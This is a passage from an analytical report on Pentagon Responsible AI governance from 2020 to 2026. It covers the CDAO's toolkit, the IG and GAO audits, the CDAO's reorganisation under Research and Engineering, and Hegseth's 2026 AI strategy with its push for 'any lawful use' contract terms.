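OUSD(P) had a seat on the Working Council that helped build the first toolkit, but no public record shows what, if anything, its staff contributed. The office's clearest influence came through its Directive 3000.09, because the CDAO offered the voluntary toolkit as a way to show the consistency with the AI Ethical Principles that the directive requires. In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna proposed a version of the toolkit for the directive's compulsory reviews, to be refined in mock reviews (*DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2024). They wanted to use the directive as a "pathfinder" for putting the same requirement into other policies.

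For generative AI, the public evidence points only to the CDAO. *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* (Breaking Defense, 2024) quotes Johnson as saying that "our division wrote the Department's policy on generative AI". No public record shows that OUSD(P) contributed to the toolkit that followed.

The Adoption Strategy has more signs of Policy's influence. It takes its reasons for urgency, above all deterring China, from the 2022 National Defense Strategy and directs AI investment toward the operational problems identified there. OUSD(P) also had a standing seat on the CDAO Council. According to Clark, in *DOD increases AI capacity through strategy, alignment*, Horowitz cited the strategy updates in January 2024 as a way to align AI adoption with broader defense strategy. But Clark credited the CDAO with developing the Adoption Strategy. The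 CDAO could have borrowed from a published defense strategy without Policy's help, and no public record identifies a passage that OUSD(P) or Horowitz's office wrote.

### Can a voluntary toolkit change anything?

One objection to the toolkit is that a team under pressure can ignore it. In a GAO survey of ten AI projects, four respondents said no requirements for their project matched DoD's Responsible AI tenets, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported.

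The CDAO argues that teams should want to use the toolkit because assurance gets systems into service faster. When Hicks launched the Adoption Strategy, she said that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", Defense and Munitions reported. Soldiers are more willing to use software they trust, and the paperwork from SHIELD can help a project through legal and security reviews. At a CDAO conference in 2024, Johnson said that shared processes could also spare allies from retesting each other's models, Breaking Defense reported. His team had already developed a version with NATO.

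This argument is reasonable, and it explains why a compulsory checklist might backfire. Johnson and Hanna noted that existing assessments can overwhelm a small team, and people who have to fill in forms often do it badly. The Department of Defense can also encourage use of the toolkit without requiring it, as it does in its guide to AI cybersecurity, which tells readers to use the two together. But the claim about speed needs evidence. Johnson and Hanna wanted the toolkit to help track how Responsible AI affects mission success, and the CDAO has not published results that would settle the question.

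Even if assurance does speed up most projects, teams have the least incentive to do it on the systems DoD most needs assessed. The pump team loses little by writing down its desert problem, but a team whose system would fail its own gates has a good reason not to start the assessment. Directive 3000.09 partly solves this for weapons by making senior officials ask for the evidence. But it probably doesn't cover target-ranking software, whose developers can skip SHIELD even though their mistakes could kill people.

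## Did the arrangement work, and what is left of it?

The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, reported on the CDAO in November 2024, and GAO auditors did so in October 2026. Both found the CDAO behind on basic work such as writing charters and filling posts. The Inspector General did not interview OUSD(P) and GAO did not survey it, so outsiders know much less about how well Policy did its share.

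### The Inspector General's findings

Between January 2023 and June 2024, the DoD Inspector General (2024) examined how well the CDAO was governing AI. It had planned to review both the CDAO's policymaking and its AI purchases, but found so much unfinished policy work that it left the purchases out of the review.

In June 2024, the CDAO's charter, an instruction to go with it, and a plan for carrying out the 2023 Adoption Strategy were all still drafts. Hicks had wanted the charter two years earlier. Officials blamed its delay on the amount of coordination it needed across DoD and on a staff shortage in the office that publishes such directives.

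The delay confused people, above all in the CDAO and the office of the Chief Information Officer. Hicks had told the CDAO to create "enabling digital infrastructure", but the Chief Information Officer already ran policy on DoD's information systems. The two offices disagreed about what counted as infrastructure, and both worried that their duties overlapped. More than 60 official documents still belonged to the four bodies that DoD had merged into the CDAO in 2022, so someone checking who owned a data rule in 2024 might have found a closed office listed. The new drafts would have cancelled or absorbed only six of those documents.

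John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. He argued that the plan for the Adoption Strategy didn't need formal approval because Hicks had signed the strategy and his colleagues were already following the plan. This is probably why GAO dates the plan to March 2024, while the Inspector General still called it a draft in June. Turner conceded that DoD might not be getting the full benefits of AI but wanted the report to attribute this to DoD's "organizationally siloed structure". The Inspector General refused because the evaluators had no evidence for that explanation.

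The charter came out four days after the report, but the instruction was still to come. The charter must have been nearly finished by the time the report appeared, though Turner had seen a draft of the audit by September, and that may have sped up the work.

None of this shows that the CDAO and Policy were confused about each other's jobs. The evaluators' example was a dispute with the Chief Information Officer, and their list of reviewed documents did not include the Role Clarity memo, which had separated the CDAO's work from Policy's.

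### GAO's review

GAO's review was broader and looked at Responsible AI directly. The Senate Armed Services Committee had called for the review in its report on the 2025 defense bill, and GAO worked on it from September 2024 until publishing it on 14 October 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that DoD had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. According to EconoTimes, the officials thought the real number was probably higher.

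Very few people at the CDAO worked full time on making those uses responsible. In 2023 a staffing memo authorized ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Bot Mutiny reported that the CDAO had filled three of them by February 2026, and that CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. These three people were supposed to supply the guidance and tools that everyone else needed, not check 378 systems themselves.

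The Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025, so the services could not turn to it for help. CDAO officials blamed the break on the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide project on AI risk. Officials from four parts of DoD told GAO about problems in those months that meetings could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn from others' practices while setting up its own oversight.

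The Pathway called for a council charter in 2022. The council still had none in October 2026, and GAO warned that the council "is at risk of lapsing again". A charter would set members' duties and how often they meet, but it wouldn't give them more time to attend, so GAO was right to treat staffing as a separate problem.

CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as incomplete. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared this with DoD's own targets of 56% complete by the end of fiscal year 2024, 76% a year later and 84% by the end of fiscal year 2026. The 35 finished lines are about 55% of the total, so in April 2026 DoD had not quite reached the level it had planned for September 2024.

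That percentage measures only whether offices finished their assigned tasks, so a published memo counts the same as a working test method. According to Bureaucracy Times' account of the review, the CDAO had no measure of how far DoD was putting Responsible AI into practice.

### Ten uses of AI

GAO surveyed ten parts of DoD about one use of AI each to see what happened in individual projects. It chose the five military services, three agencies (the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency), and the commands for special operations and cyber operations. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, software that carries out several steps of a task on its own.

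Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or started to, and seven had taken steps toward carrying out oversight. The answers about the systems themselves were less reassuring. Four respondents knew of no requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets, and four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any.

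Some of the problems were practical. The Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. The Air Force respondent said companies disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of their proprietary models. That makes the "traceable" principle hard to satisfy, even for a willing project team.

As GAO acknowledged, ten hand-picked cases can't show how common these problems are. The survey also ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, almost entirely while the council was not meeting, so it measured the program at a low point. GAO later updated its case summaries with information through March 2026.

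GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the council and address the Responsible AI Division's staffing. DoD agreed to both recommendations by email, but they remained open in late October, and GAO set no deadline. GAO also suggested that Congress consider requiring DoD to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. In August 2024, DoD had told GAO that it would label its AI jobs by September 2026 to help identify its AI workforce, but it had not updated GAO by September 2025. Given that history, DoD's emailed agreement is weak evidence that it will fill the division's posts.

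GAO's review adds almost nothing about Policy. OUSD(P) was not one of the ten respondents, and GAO describes Responsible AI as carried out by the CDAO and DoD's "components" in general. Summaries of the review in Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes mention no finding about OUSD(P) either. Policy finished one of its three Pathway tasks when it updated Directive 3000.09 in 2023. The other two, on planning guidance and allies, could be among the 29 unfinished lines, which the summaries do not identify.

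### The CDAO moves down a level

On 14 August 2025, the day GAO's survey closed, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO from his direct supervision to that of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service, Feinberg wanted to put AI strategy, development and implementation under one official and to connect research more closely with operations. He also wanted to settle who would manage and pay for DoD's main AI platforms, and to simplify oversight. CDAO (2025) said the change would speed up DoD's adoption of AI and help carry out the White House's AI Action Plan.

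The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the first director of the JAIC, said that whatever the intent, the military would hear that AI "isn't a priority".

Two other critics were Radha Iyengar Plumb, who had headed the CDAO, and Horowitz, who had run the policy office. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) argued that putting the CDAO in a research office would signal to the military that AI was still experimental, and would push the CDAO's plans through slower administrative and budget channels. Its main example was a program to connect data and decisions across the armed forces, in which CDAO staff worked directly with military users and senior leaders. The program produced a basic working version in 18 months and was in use around the world six months later.

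Their objection was mostly about speed, which was also Feinberg's stated aim. They rejected the "false dichotomy" between fast adoption and responsible use, and credited human oversight and accountability rules with guarding against catastrophic risks. But they did not predict that the move would weaken the CDAO's work on ethics.

Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, defended the move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said it had made AI more prominent and freed the CDAO from running its own business office, so staff could concentrate on delivering systems. He could point to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives DoD personnel generative AI tools. Mapes was praising his own chain of command, and Plumb and Horowitz were defending a structure they had helped to run.

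The evidence so far favors the critics on Responsible AI. CDAO officials cited the restructuring after the move as a reason for leaving Responsible AI posts empty, though the critics had not raised this problem. The council started meeting again in August 2025, but that may be a coincidence.

The move also put the CDAO a level below USD(P), its former equal, because it now reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. If the CDAO and Policy disagreed about Responsible AI, the CDAO would presumably have to persuade that under secretary to take up its case.

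Congress could reverse the change. It had already ordered the Defense Innovation Unit to report directly to the Secretary, after officials complained that reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering had limited the unit's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggested lawmakers might consider the same for the CDAO. Even so, Emil Michael, the under secretary, included the Defense Innovation Unit in his 2025 consolidation of DoD's technology offices, according to Federal News Network.

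### A new meaning for "Responsible AI"

Hegseth set the CDAO's new priorities in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wanted an "AI-first" force and ordered seven "pace-setting projects", from new ways of fighting with AI to software agents for office work. The CDAO was to rank DoD's priority AI projects by speed and impact and report on them every month. It also had to arrange for new commercial models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release.

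Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use. He told Michael to set up a monthly board that could waive requirements not set by law. The AI Ethical Principles are DoD policy, and Hegseth did not exempt them from waiver. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not define alignment. AI researchers usually use the word to mean getting a system to do what its developers or users intend.

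He discussed Responsible AI in a single paragraph, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". His two main demands were that DoD not use models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers, and that it use models free of company usage policies that could limit lawful military applications.

The CDAO had 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a main criterion in purchasing. The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into DoD's contracts for AI services. Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memo.

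This is a large change in emphasis. The 2020 principles mostly cover DoD's own conduct, promising that its people will use judgment, test their systems and be able to switch them off. Hegseth's paragraph is mostly about suppliers, particularly what a company may build into a model or forbid its military customers to do. DoD could satisfy both by buying a model without usage limits and then testing it thoroughly. Hegseth did not revoke the principles, and in October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as DoD's way of implementing them. But he did not mention them, and a CDAO official under orders to align old policy with the new strategy has little reason to protect a rule that takes time to follow.

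The Pentagon has a reasonable case for refusing companies' limits. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that its maker won't turn it off during an operation, and voters have no say over a company's terms of use. In June 2026 Trump extended this approach to other national security agencies, ordering them to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. He also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

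The AI company Anthropic wanted assurances that DoD would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but DoD refused and labeled the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). An appeals court upheld the label in September 2026. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case.

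The argument about company limits leaves open what limits DoD should set for itself. If contracts allow any lawful use, any restraint beyond the law has to come from DoD's own policies. That makes the AI Ethical Principles more important and the CDAO's vacant Responsible AI posts a bigger problem.

Trump gave some related work to others. His memorandum gave the Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The memorandum does not mention the CDAO, although the CDAO's charter gives it the lead on AI assurance policy inside DoD. The two roles can coexist, but the CDAO is no longer the obvious place to look for DoD's testing standards.

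Hegseth assigned Policy no task in the unclassified text of his strategy. He assigned work to four other under secretaries, the Chief Information Officer and the Joint Staff. He also issued a classified annex, which could include a task for Policy.

### Who makes AI policy now?

According to GAO, the CDAO's own Policy Branch plans to write new AI policy and adjust existing rules to match executive branch guidance. Its staff use "sandboxes", in which officials from several agencies compare a specific AI use with DoD's existing policies and look for gaps, risks and problems with safety or performance. Another CDAO branch plans to collect lessons from Responsible AI tools across DoD to inform new policy.

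At least two leaders of the CDAO's policy work, Clark Cully and Kaleb Redden, had earlier been advisors in OUSD(P). Cully had written parts of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, according to his CDAO biography. Redden, the deputy for policy in 2026, had also worked on AUKUS at the White House. CDAO's *Kaleb Redden* describes his team's focus as driving the adoption of data, analytics and AI. So the CDAO probably had people who understood how Policy worked, even though official documents gave the two offices few joint tasks.

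It is harder to tell what happened to the policy office. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia* reported that when Horowitz left in August 2024, a Pentagon spokesperson could not confirm whether a successor had been chosen. An undated Department of Defense leadership page, *Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities*, lists an acting head, the word "Vacant" and the name Jason Hamm, but does not make clear how they relate.

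On 20 January 2025, Trump appointed Austin Dahmer as deputy assistant secretary for "Strategy and Force Development", according to his Department of War biography. Horowitz's title also included "Force Development", but Dahmer's drops "Emerging Capabilities". Dahmer came from the staff of Senator Josh Hawley, where he had worked mainly on the military balance with China, and later moved up to perform the duties of the deputy under secretary for policy. The AI policy team's staff may have stayed in the renamed office or moved elsewhere in OUSD(P), so the new title doesn't prove that DoD closed the team.

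Policy's formal power to approve autonomous weapons belongs to the under secretary, USD(P), so it did not depend on Horowitz's office. But the under secretary still needs staff who can judge a request. Unless DoD has replaced the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, a service that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must still address its request to the director of an office that no longer exists under that name.
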